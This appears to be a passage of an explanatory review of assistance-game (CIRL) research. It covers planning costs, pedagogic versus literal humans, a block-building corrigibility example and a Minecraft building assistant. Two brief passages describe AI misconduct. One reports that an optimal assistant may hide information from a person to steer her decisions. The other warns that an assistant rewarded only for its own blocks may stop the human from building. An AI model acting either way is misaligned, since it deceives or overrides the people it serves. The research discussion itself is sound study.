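In a second test, a human and a Mars rover take turns steering the rover around a five-by-five grid with four rocks, and only the human knows which kinds of rock are worth collecting. The standard planners ran out of memory once the rover could move more than one square per turn. The modified one handled two squares per turn for each player but took up to two hours. Even with the modified update, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider this kind of planning too slow to run while a robot is helping someone. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), early experiments, including these, covered around ten or fewer possible values of θ, compared with about 10⁴⁰⁰ in the environment used in that paper.

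Being able to solve the game at all let Malik and colleagues look at what the optimal pair does. In the two-recipe example, the robot starts with meat. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would be a wasted turn if she were cooking alone, but here it tells the robot that she doesn't want soup. (Bread would have worked as well in the two-turn version above, so even this game has more than one optimal pair.)

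They compared this with an IRL robot and a human who cooks as if alone. She picks at random among the ingredients her recipe needs, either bread or meat for a sandwich and any of the three for soup. If she prepares bread, the robot's probability that she wants a sandwich rises only from 50 to 60 percent. In games with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

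### Humans who slip, and humans who don't teach

With the modified update, Malik and colleagues could also relax the assumption that the human never makes a mistake. The planner needs to know how likely each of her actions is, and that probability can be any function π of the values Q. The update then uses an average where it previously used the maximum:

V(σ, s) = R(s) + γ Σ π(aᴴ | Q) Q(s, aᴴ, σ).

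For a Boltzmann-rational human, π is proportional to exp(βQ), where β is her rationality constant. In the soup column of the table above, one action is worth 1 and three are worth 0, so she prepares tomatoes 98 percent of the time when β is 5 but only 48 percent when β is 1. The planner can account for these mistakes when it chooses the robot's plan, with no more computation than before.

The extension covers people who sometimes pick at random and people who make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. It describes the puzzle solver from the previous section poorly, because she can't find the action with the highest value. Even a careless human in this model knows exactly how the robot will respond to everything she might do, and she slips only after taking all of that into account. The robot also has to know π, so the extension still assumes that the robot can compute how the human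 plays, although it no longer assumes that she plays perfectly.

Malik and colleagues used games with three ingredients and four recipes to test what happens when the robot is wrong about how the human chooses her actions. Their simulated humans were either pedagogic or literal. A pedagogic human considers what the robot will learn from her actions, while a literal human acts as if she were alone. Each was also either rational or Boltzmann-rational. The table shows the percentage of games in which the human and robot made the right meal.

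| Actual human | Robot expects pedagogic, rational | Robot expects pedagogic, Boltzmann | Robot expects literal, rational | Robot expects literal, Boltzmann | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.4 | 93.9 |
| Pedagogic, Boltzmann | 96.1 | 96.9 | 97.2 | 75.2 | 91.4 |
| Literal, rational | 74.3 | 68.6 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 69.9 |
| Literal, Boltzmann | 35.7 | 40.9 | 37.8 | 48.4 | 40.7 |

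The pair succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on average when the human was pedagogic, even if the human made mistakes. Success fell to about 70 percent with literal humans who were rational and about 40 percent with literal humans who weren't. Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching makes the pair more robust to human error. A follow-up with 20 kinds of simulated human, some of them biased toward doing nothing, showed the same pattern.

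The robot's expectations mattered far less. Three of the four robots averaged between 76 and 77 percent, and the fourth averaged 66 percent. A robot that expected a rational literal human still succeeded every time with a rational pedagogic one. At least in a game this small, then, a robot can do well without computing the human's policy exactly. But a better model of the human may not solve the problem, because designers can't choose how people behave. When the human was both literal and careless, even the robot trained for her failed more than half the time.

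It therefore matters whether real people teach, and Malik and colleagues tested this in a small pilot study. Twelve people aged 18 to 25, ten of them with technical backgrounds, cooked with two virtual robots, one trained with CIRL and one with IRL. The robot moved first, and each pair had two turns. Every participant played once with each robot at each difficulty level, which ranged from two recipes to five.

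Overall, the CIRL robot did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was clearly better only with five recipes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with. Many said they behaved the same way with both robots. One described "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible", so she was teaching whichever robot she worked with. If most participants did this, the CIRL robot's advantage came from interpreting their choices correctly.

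The main paper calls this study very preliminary, which is fairer than the appendix's claim of strong evidence. Each comparison at a given difficulty rests on 12 games per robot. The researchers also told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer", so participants didn't have to guess how each robot would interpret their actions. Malik and colleagues wanted to test longer games, but planning for those took so much computation that they could solve them only approximately, so they stayed with two turns. They acknowledge that people may find it harder to teach over a longer game.

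### The shortcut needs a human who knows θ

The modified update computes the human's best action separately for each state, and the state includes θ. That makes sense only if she knows θ when she chooses an action. CIRL's two assumptions are therefore connected, since her knowledge of the reward function lets the robot compute her policy this efficiently.

Suppose instead that she doesn't know which of the two meals she would enjoy, and that each is equally likely. The update still uses the best action in each column of the cooking table, which is bread or nothing in one and tomatoes in the other, and gives the plan a value of 1. But she can't tell which column she is in, so she has to make the same choice in both and can average at most 0.5. The update doubles the plan's value because it assumes she knows which meal she would enjoy. During play, the robot would also wrongly take tomatoes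 as proof that she wants soup, when she was only guessing.

To fix the calculation, the planner has to base the human's choice on what she does know, which may be everything she has experienced so far. The hidden state must then contain the food prepared, θ and her private history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that cooperative games with private information normally require this.

If she tastes something in each turn and either likes it or doesn't, the number of possible histories doubles every turn, reaching 1,024 after ten turns and over a million after twenty. The coordinator's list now needs an action for every history. With three actions and ten tastings, the number of possible lists has 489 digits. A summary can sometimes replace the full history, but somebody has to know which summary she uses. For example, if all ten tastings were of the same dish and only the number she liked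 matters, 11 entries are enough.

The planner also can no longer look up her best action in a column. Even with the robot's plan fixed, she would have to average over the values of θ that fit her experience and consider what she might learn from another taste. She would then face a POMDP of her own, which the planner would have to solve for every robot plan it considers.

Computing the human's policy can become hard again even if she knows θ. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player sees only part of the world and keeps receiving private observations. These games are as hard to solve as general two-player decentralised POMDPs, whereas CIRL is easier because it has only a single private fact.

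Private observations also change what a good robot does. Emmons and colleagues show that if a Boltzmann-rational human makes more mistakes when she has complete information, the robot may do best to hide some of it to make her decision easier. A robot that perfectly computed its best response to her could therefore behave in a way she would probably resent.

Chan and colleagues avoided most of this computation in the assistive bandit by giving the human a fixed learning rule. A designer who drops the assumption that the human knows θ must either assume a particular kind of learner, as they did, or solve a much harder computational problem.

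### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Even when the human knows θ, the modified update leaves one source of exponential growth, because a robot plan needs a reply to every human action. In July 2026, Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* that no efficient method can remove this difficulty in general. They also found methods that do as well as the proof allows.

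Their game consists of many short rounds:

1. The human sees her preference for this round and takes an action.
2. The robot sees her action, but not her preference, and responds.
3. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1, and both see how large it is.

Only what the players have learned carries over from one round to the next. With N possible preferences, M_H human actions and M_A robot actions, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. If all three numbers are ten, there are 10²⁰ pairs.

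As in the cooking game, once the robot's replies are fixed, the best human action for each preference can be worked out separately. This removes the first factor and leaves ten billion robot policies. To avoid trying them all, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat a robot policy as a menu that pairs each human action with one reply. The human picks the pair that best suits her current preference. Adding an item never makes a menu worse for her, and the same item adds no more to a long menu than to a shorter one contained in it. Mathematicians call the second property submodularity and already have fast methods for finding good menus of this kind.

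The method first finds the best menu of mixtures, in which the reply to one action might be half bread and half tomatoes. This step is easy. It then replaces each mixture with a single reply, chosen at random in the same proportions, which can lose reward. Suppose she has k actions, and the reply that would satisfy her makes up a share of 1/k in each mixture. The chance that it is never chosen is (1 − 1/k)^k. This chance is 25 percent for two actions and 35 percent for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37 percent, as k grows. The method therefore keeps at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the value of the mixed menu.

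This gives the main guarantee. Over many rounds, the pair earns at least 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences, minus a loss that becomes negligible when averaged over the rounds.

### Why 63 percent is the limit

The proof that no efficient method can guarantee more uses a game that we can picture in a kitchen. The human has 20 buttons that only send a signal. The robot can cook 40 meals, each of which would please her in some moods but not others. It can assign at most 20 different meals to the buttons, so the best pair of policies uses the 20 meals that together cover the most moods. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 meals from 40.

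This is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best possible coverage is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Any method for solving assistance games would also solve maximum coverage, so the same limit applies to assistance games.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend the result to players who learn over many rounds. Unless RP = NP, an efficient learning method designed to achieve more than 63 percent will, in some games, either keep losing reward at a nearly constant rate or need an impractical number of rounds. Few computer scientists believe that RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, with only a limited chance of missing a solution.

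The limit concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict that an assistant will get 63 percent of the possible reward. The kitchen is difficult because she has more moods than buttons; with a button for every mood, the pair could agree on what each one meant and get every meal right. Still, the result applies under conditions that favour the robot, since she knows exactly what she wants, her actions carry no penalty, and she will follow any policy the method computes for her.

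### Two players who learn separately

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also show how the two players can reach the 63 percent guarantee without a single planner choosing both policies. The human runs the planner's method herself, using her past preferences, and follows the policy it gives her. The robot runs a separate learning process for each human action. Whenever she acts, it picks a reply, sees the reward and updates its estimate of which reply works best after that action.

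The robot can learn this way only if the human is fairly predictable, because each change in her policy makes some of what it has learned out of date. The researchers therefore chose a central method that rarely switches policies and a learning process for the robot that adapts quickly when the best reply changes. The pair's total regret is at most the sum of the central method's regret, the robot's losses while it adapts after each switch, and a small allowance for the chance of unusually many switches.

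Over T rounds, this regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. The limit on average regret per round therefore becomes ten times smaller only when the pair plays 10,000 times as many rounds. The limit also grows with the number of actions. With ten actions each, and with the unknown constant in the formula set to 1, it is 100 × T^(3/4). That is smaller than T only after 100 million rounds, and the limit is uninformative before then. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary, so the pair could learn much faster.

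A second version reduces the growth to roughly the square root of T, and no method can do better except by logarithmic factors. It requires the players to agree on a code before they start. Whenever the human switches policies, she plays a secret random sequence of actions to alert the robot, then uses further actions to spell out the robot's new policy. With three actions each and 10,000 rounds, the alert takes 17 rounds and the policy takes three. Her actions in those 20 rounds have nothing to do with what she wants at the time. A program could do this, but a person probably wouldn't put up with it.

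These methods rely on several conditions that a real assistant might not meet:

- The human sees her true preference in every round, so the first assumption of CIRL remains.
- She follows a prescribed algorithm that involves a demanding optimisation problem. The robot doesn't have to compute her policy, but only because she computes it.
- The robot sees the reward. In the assistive bandit it never does, and in practice it would probably have to rely on ratings, which people can get wrong.
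- The preferences don't respond to what the players do.

The last condition matters for the listener whose taste depends on what the assistant plays. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can happen without it when an opponent chooses each preference after studying the players' past behaviour. Suppose there are three possible preferences and two signals. The best fixed code, chosen in hindsight, would be right in at least two thirds of the rounds. But the players are still learning separately, and in every round there is some preference they would get right at most half the time. The opponent always picks that one, so they score at least a sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed code, however long they play. A listener's taste is unlikely to change in such a systematically harmful way, but the guarantee does not cover her.

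The robot's half of the method looks easier to use with real people. The robot needs to know only which actions it can take and what reward followed, and its regret limit doesn't depend on the human running the central method. If she simply had stable habits, the robot should still learn good replies to them, although the pair might settle on a poor code and lose the 63 percent guarantee. But the theory covers only separate rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to extend it to long interactions under a single fixed preference, which is the situation CIRL was meant to describe.

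## A block-building game and the human who does not follow the expected policy

Even a robot that could compute an optimal policy pair instantly would have to find out whether the human is following her half of it. She may be following her half of a different optimal pair, or she may not be trying to teach the robot at all.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) gives a simple example of the first problem. A human wants either a red object or a blue one, and she can press a red or a blue button. The robot sees which button she presses and picks up an object. The obvious convention is that each button stands for the object of its own colour. The opposite convention works just as well, as with the routes that could stand for liking or disliking lava.

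If the human and the robot each choose a convention at random, their conventions match half the time. She always gets the object she wants when they match and the wrong one when they don't. If she is equally likely to want either colour, the robot would do as well on average by ignoring the buttons and guessing.

She will notice that she has the wrong object, but if she and the robot both respond by switching conventions, they still won't match. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses a similar problem. Two players each choose one of two levers, see what the other chose, and then choose again. They lose a point whenever their choices differ. If they match in the first round, both could repeat their choice or both could switch. These rules are equally good, so the players can't tell from the first round which one to use, and a player who repeats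 will always fail in the second round with a partner who switches.

People often avoid such traps by choosing whatever stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Fisac and colleagues expect people to match the colours for this reason, and they think robots will need to account for this. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposes training systems to cooperate with partners they have never met, using only the differences that any partner could recognise. Suppose nine levers each give 1 point if both players pull the same one, and a tenth gives 0.9. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random average 0.11 points. Systems trained this way pick the tenth lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

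This works only if the game contains such a difference. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which language models have to coordinate on levers. The researchers shuffle the lever numbers separately for each player so that both can't just pull lever 1. In another game, no choice is best for strangers, and success depends largely on whether the players already share an arbitrary convention. A robot working with a person has the same problem whenever their signals have no natural meaning.

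### Literal and pedagogic people

The second problem is that the human may be literal, meaning she isn't sending signals at all. A literal robot assumes this, as in ordinary IRL, but a pragmatic robot interprets her actions as if she were pedagogic.

Fisac and colleagues used a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread to show what a matched pair can gain. In one example the human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad. She makes the same moves with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, and on her second turn she waits. The literal robot learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added spinach to remove any doubt, so it concludes that she wants soup.

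In games with four recipes, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair made the right meal 97 percent of the time when the human made few mistakes (a rationality constant of 5), compared with 46 percent for a literal human paired with an IRL robot. With a very erratic human (a constant of 1), the figures were 29 and 24 percent, so teaching helped little. But the simulated humans always behaved as their robot expected, so the results don't measure what happens when a pragmatic robot meets someone who isn't teaching.

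Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a literal human for a pedagogic one or the reverse. In their opening example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to work out whether walking on the grass is too, by watching someone walk to a goal. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

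Suppose the robot starts out 50 percent sure that the grass is forbidden, then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot raises its belief to two thirds, while a pragmatic robot becomes certain. If she is pedagogic, the literal robot is merely too cautious, and a second walk on the pavement raises its belief to 80 percent. But if she is literal and the grass is allowed, she had an even chance of taking the pavement, and the pragmatic robot is wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden.

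### A ranking of the four pairs

Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible pairs always rank in the same order, in any game where both players receive the same reward. From best to worst, with ties allowed, the order is:

1. Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot.
2. Pedagogic human, literal robot.
3. Literal human, literal robot.
4. Literal human, pragmatic robot.

The proof takes three steps. The first pair does at least as well as the second because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human. The second does at least as well as the third because a pedagogic human by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human would. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. The proof requires only that the human do no worse with a literal robot than if she hadn't tried to teach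 it, so she doesn't have to teach optimally.

So if the robot is wrong about the human, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does better than a pragmatic robot with a literal human. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust. That is right about the worst case, but these two pairs differ in the human as well as the robot, and a designer can choose only the robot. The pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one when the human is pedagogic, and the literal robot does at least as well when the human is literal. The proof doesn't establish which of these differences is larger, so the better choice on average depends on the game and on how many people teach.

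### What people did when asked to teach

Milli and Dragan then turned to real demonstrations. For *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had recruited 60 people online to steer across a grid of coloured tiles. The goal was worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. The researchers told every participant which colours were safe. Half only had to collect points. The others also knew that another person would watch their route and use it to cross a different grid, and that their own bonus would grow if that person scored well.

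The people who were teaching walked through several safe colours when white tiles would have done, and they looped back and forth over safe tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who were just doing the task. The two groups won about the same number of points, since wandering over safe tiles lost them no points. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, learned the true rewards better from the teaching routes. This result with real people supports the middle step of Milli and Dragan's ranking, at least for a task where teaching loses no points.

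Milli and Dragan gave these routes to a literal robot and a pragmatic one, and counted how often each picked the right one of the eight reward functions. The pragmatic robot used a model of teaching from cognitive science, with settings chosen in earlier work to match these demonstrations. As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. The pragmatic robot should have been clearly ahead of the literal one with pedagogic people, but it did slightly worse, though that difference was not statistically significant.

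When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulations of the teaching model, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one. Its failure to do so with real people therefore had to come from differences between them and the model. One difference was that some people who were asked to teach behaved literally. The literal model better described 89.7 percent of the participants who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 percent of those who were teaching. In simulations where 30 percent of the teachers were literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

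That still leaves most of the result unexplained, because a pragmatic robot with 90 percent accuracy would have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in other, still unidentified ways, and that these departures hurt the pragmatic robot's performance more than the literal one's. This fits how the two robots learn, because a pragmatic robot draws conclusions from the signals a person didn't send and so needs to be right about which signals she would have sent.

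### A better prediction can give a worse inference

A better model of the human, the obvious fix, did not improve the pragmatic robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan gave the robot a blend of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone.

They use a small invented dataset to explain how this can happen. A person has one of two goals and gives one of three signals. The first signal comes only from people with goal 1, the third only from people with goal 2, and the middle one from both. The data contain three signals from people with goal 1 and six from people with goal 2, and a third of each group's signals are the middle one.

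| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the middle signal under goal 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of the middle signal under goal 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Belief in goal 2 after the middle signal | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Model A matches the signals exactly and makes the data four times as likely as model B does. But two of the three middle signals came from people with goal 2, so a robot infers the goal more accurately with model B. The probability of the true goals across all nine cases is 0.148 under model B and 0.125 under model A.

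The example depends on a second error. Both robots assume that the goals are equally common, although goal 2 is twice as common in the data, and model B's mistake happens to compensate for this. With the right prior, model A would do better. The practical warning still holds, because a real robot is likely to have several things slightly wrong, and fixing one of them can make its inferences worse.

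Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, propose that the robot should work out how each person teaches while it learns what she wants. It keeps a joint belief over θ and a teaching strategy φ, and after each action u in situation x it updates both:

b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) × π(u | x, θ, φ).

In one example, a person points to one short screw and the robot has to sort ten screws into short and long. The person may point to roughly the longest screw that still counts as short, or to any short screw at random. A robot that wrongly expects the first strategy will treat a randomly chosen short screw as the cut-off and put too many screws in the box for long ones.

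Over 100,000 simulated users, the robot with the joint belief made fewer mistakes than robots that assumed one strategy for everyone. Even when it started with an inaccurate belief, giving the two strategies equal probability although 90 percent of users followed the first, it overtook a robot that always assumed the first. This takes repeated interaction, because in the first round the robot has learned nothing about the person.

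Losey and O'Malley's robot succeeded where Milli and Dragan's blended model did not, probably because the users behaved differently. In the screw example, every simulated person followed one of the two strategies on the robot's list and never switched. The people in the coloured-tile task did things that neither model described. As an alternative, Milli and Dragan suggest using simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

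### Building with a robot that can't be corrected

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defended pragmatic robots by showing how a literal one can get stuck. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, and only the human knows which. They have already stacked one block on another. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one on top and one at the side. The human places the third block and the robot the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

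A literal human who wants the wide shape always places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, both placements are equally good, so she does each half the time. Let b be the literal robot's belief in the wide shape before she moves. After it sees a block at the side, its belief is at most

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b at 0.2, the limit is 0.33. The robot still thinks the tall shape is twice as likely, so it places the last block on top. If she places her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side, so she gets that shape whatever she does.

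The same happens whenever b is below one third, because the limit is then below one half. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Assuming a more rational human doesn't raise it, because a perfectly rational literal human who wants the tall shape still places half her blocks at the side. In general, if k actions are best under the true goal, m are best under its rival, and the k actions are all among the m, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). If the same actions are best under both goals, the robot learns nothing.

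They call the literal robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the person can't correct it within the step. This is true of their game, but the game gives her few options. She can't remove a block or say no, and the analysis leaves out strange moves, such as putting a block far away, which in practice would usually make a robot lose confidence and stop.

### Four levels of reasoning

To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot reason through a short series of imagined players:

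- H0 is a literal human, who considers only her own task.
- R1 is a literal robot, which assumes it is watching H0.
- H2 is a pedagogic human, who predicts how R1 will reply to each of her moves.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which assumes it is watching H2. This is the robot that actually acts.

H2's reasoning depends on R1 making occasional mistakes, which are more common when R1 is less sure of the goal. The last two columns show H2's expected reward when b = 0.2 and R1 has a rationality constant of 1.

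| H2 places a block | R1 replies at the side | R1 replies on top | If she wants wide | If she wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the side | 34% | 66% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | 88% | 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If H2 wants the wide shape, she does better to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, the top is better, because R1 is then sure of the goal and less likely to spoil the shape. The two placements were equally good for H0, but H2's choice shows which shape she wants. R3 therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, and its belief approaches certainty as the human it models becomes more rational.

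With the numbers in the table, R3's belief in the wide shape after a block at the side is 31 percent if H2's rationality constant is 1, 71 percent if it is 5, and 95 percent if it is 10. H2's preference depends on how careless she thinks R1 is. If R1's constant is 10 instead of 1, H2 gains 0.0025 points by placing her block on top when she wants the tall shape, a difference so small that only a nearly perfect reasoner would act on it. If R1 never made mistakes, she would gain nothing.

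A person building with blocks is unlikely to make this calculation. She might reach the same convention more simply, by noticing that a block on top would be wrong for the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest something similar when they describe the result as a focal point, where the literal human's behaviour stands out to both players.

Their experiments are also calculations, with no human participants. They computed both robots' beliefs for a range of priors and rationality constants. At a prior of 0.01, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape can't rise above 2 percent, while R3's can still come close to 100 percent.

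### When one round is enough

R3 is the product of one round of best responses, since H2 responds to R1 and R3 responds to H2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round gives an optimal policy pair for the whole game if two conditions hold:

- Each goal has its own best signals. No action that is best for H2 under one goal is also best under another.
- Signalling is free. After any of these signals, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

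Such games are called action-separable. The first condition means that R3 can identify the goal after one action, and the second means that no reward is lost in doing so. This pair of policies therefore does as well as if R3 had been given the goal at the start. No pair can do better than that, so this one is optimal.

The method checks each combination of goal, human action and robot action. With ten goals and ten actions for each player, there are 1,000 combinations, while the coordinator in the original reduction would face 100 billion options in a single turn. The method also detects when a game fails the conditions, as many will. The office supplies game fails the second condition, since a human with θ at 0.49 gives up 0.02 to send her signal. Any game with more goals than human actions fails the first. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) makes a related criticism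 of pragmatic-pedagogic methods in which the human picks the single most informative action for each goal, because the chosen actions are not guaranteed to tell all the goals apart. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games where one action is best for several goals to future work.

The method also fails on the red and blue buttons. A literal human has no reason to prefer either button, so R1 learns nothing from a press and responds to both in the same way. H2 then has no reason to prefer either button, and the method reports failure. It does not solve the coordination problem when two conventions are equally good. It can find a convention for the blocks because one is better than the other. If a block on top meant "wide", the human would have to place a wrong block to communicate that.

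### Is a pragmatic robot easier to correct?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan directly. They argue that, however accurate its model of the human, a pragmatic robot responds more to what she does and so gives her more control over the outcome. The block game is small enough to check this. With b at 0.2, and with both robots at their fully rational limits, the outcomes are:

| She places a block | Literal robot completes | Pragmatic robot completes |
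|---|---|---|
| At the side | Tall shape | Wide shape |
| On top | Tall shape | Tall shape |

With the literal robot her move makes no difference, while with the pragmatic robot she can have either shape. This is true whatever she was thinking when she placed her block, so the claim about control is correct for this game. But having control is only useful to someone who knows how to use it. If 20 percent of people want the wide shape, as the robot believes, the pairs build the right shape this often:

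| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic human | 80% | 100% |

These figures follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pragmatic robot loses 20 points with literal people because half of those who want the tall shape place their block at the side, which the robot interprets as a request for the wide shape. It gains 20 points with pedagogic people, so it is the better choice here if more than half of people are pedagogic.

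In the coloured-tile data, the pedagogic model described 70 percent of teachers better. As a rough estimate, if they all taught like H2 and the rest were literal, the pragmatic robot would succeed 88 percent of the time and the literal robot 80 percent. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only about 10 percent of people who were just doing the task. With that whole group, the pragmatic robot would succeed 64 percent of the time and the literal robot 80 percent. On these figures, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only for people who know they are teaching it. Even that may be too favourable to the pragmatic robot, because the people who tried to teach in the tile task departed from the model in ways this calculation leaves out.

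The case for the pragmatic robot is stronger when the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose the robot assigns a 20 percent probability to the wide shape, but half of people want it. The literal robot builds the tall shape every time and is right half the time. The pragmatic robot is right 75 percent of the time even if nobody teaches, because a literal person who wants the wide shape always places her block at the side. The prior has to underestimate how many people want the wide shape, though, and if it puts the probability above one third, the two robots make the same moves.

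Milli and Dragan's experiment can't settle the question of control, because the participants finished their routes before any robot interpreted them, so none of them could respond to a robot's misunderstanding by trying something else. The robots also started out treating all eight reward functions as equally likely, so the data don't include the lopsided beliefs that trap the literal block-builder. The data do count against any suggestion that a more responsive robot will understand people better on the first attempt.

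People might learn to control the pragmatic block-builder after a few games. In this example, it always places its block at the side, whatever the human does, so she has only one fact to remember about it. She wouldn't need to reason about its beliefs, and it wouldn't need to be right about hers. This would be easy to test with real people.

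## A Minecraft assistant that uses a learned model of the human

A designer who can't solve for the human's policy can choose a rule in advance for how people act, treat the person as part of the robot's environment, and plan only for the robot. Researchers have used this approach to create an assistant for Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, in a setting with far more possible goals than exact methods could handle.

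### Making the human part of the environment

The approach is older than CIRL. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) describes an assistant that watches someone pursue a goal it can't see and chooses actions that reduce the overall effort. The paper models this as a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's goal. In two game-like environments and a desktop tool for navigating folders, the assistant substantially reduced users' effort.

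In a longer version from 2014, Fern and colleagues called the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. They proved that choosing the best action in it is PSPACE-complete, even when nothing in the environment is random. Such problems can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in their size, but nobody knows a fast algorithm for them.

Rohin Shah and other researchers extended the idea to assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). According to *AssistanceZero*, they showed that finding a best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a POMDP for the robot alone. Let π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) be the fixed probability that the human takes action aᴴ in state s when she wants θ. From the robot's side, its own action aᴿ then leads to the next state s′ with probability

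P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ),

where the sum runs over her actions. When the robot sees what she did, it updates its belief by

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π_H(aᴴ | s, θ).

Planning no longer requires the coordinator's lists of human actions. In the cooking game with six recipes, the robot chooses among three options per turn instead of 2,187. Because π_H is an input, the meaning of each action is fixed before planning starts, so the players don't need to agree on a convention.

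A human whose policy is fixed can still react to the robot, for example by knocking down a wall it builds in the wrong place. But she can't change her policy in response to learning how the robot interprets her. In the office-supply game, a robot that plans around an expert who acts as if she were alone never benefits from her teaching. A best response to a fixed human policy can't do better than the optimal pair of policies, and how far it falls short depends on how much teaching would have helped.

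People also change their habits when a machine helps them. Suppose an assistant reliably finishes roofs, so the player stops starting them herself and waits for the assistant. If the assistant models her as someone who builds alone, it will take the delay as evidence that she doesn't want a roof.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, who built the Minecraft assistant, cite the 2016 CIRL paper for the claim that CIRL has an optimal human policy that depends only on the state and θ. But the policy in that paper's result also depends on the robot's belief, which lets the human stop teaching once the robot has learned θ. Leaving out the belief is a reasonable simplification, but the 2016 result doesn't justify it.

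### A house with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs

In the game, a human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Each location holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. The reward parameter θ is the finished house, which only the human can see. Each correct placement or removal earns the pair 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1.

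The houses come from an earlier project that asked people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues held some out for testing and estimated that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant's task is easier than one might expect from that number, because houses have floors, walls and roofs, and the assistant can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks. It needs to know very little about θ to help dig a foundation, but a lot to add decorations.

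A wrong guess in this game does little harm beyond wasting time, because removing a misplaced block wins back the lost point. An assistant that sends emails or cuts timber would need to be more careful.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting assistant built none of the house. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. After several changes to the training, the best version built 7 percent of the house. One of those changes rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

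### Predicting the goal and planning with the predictions

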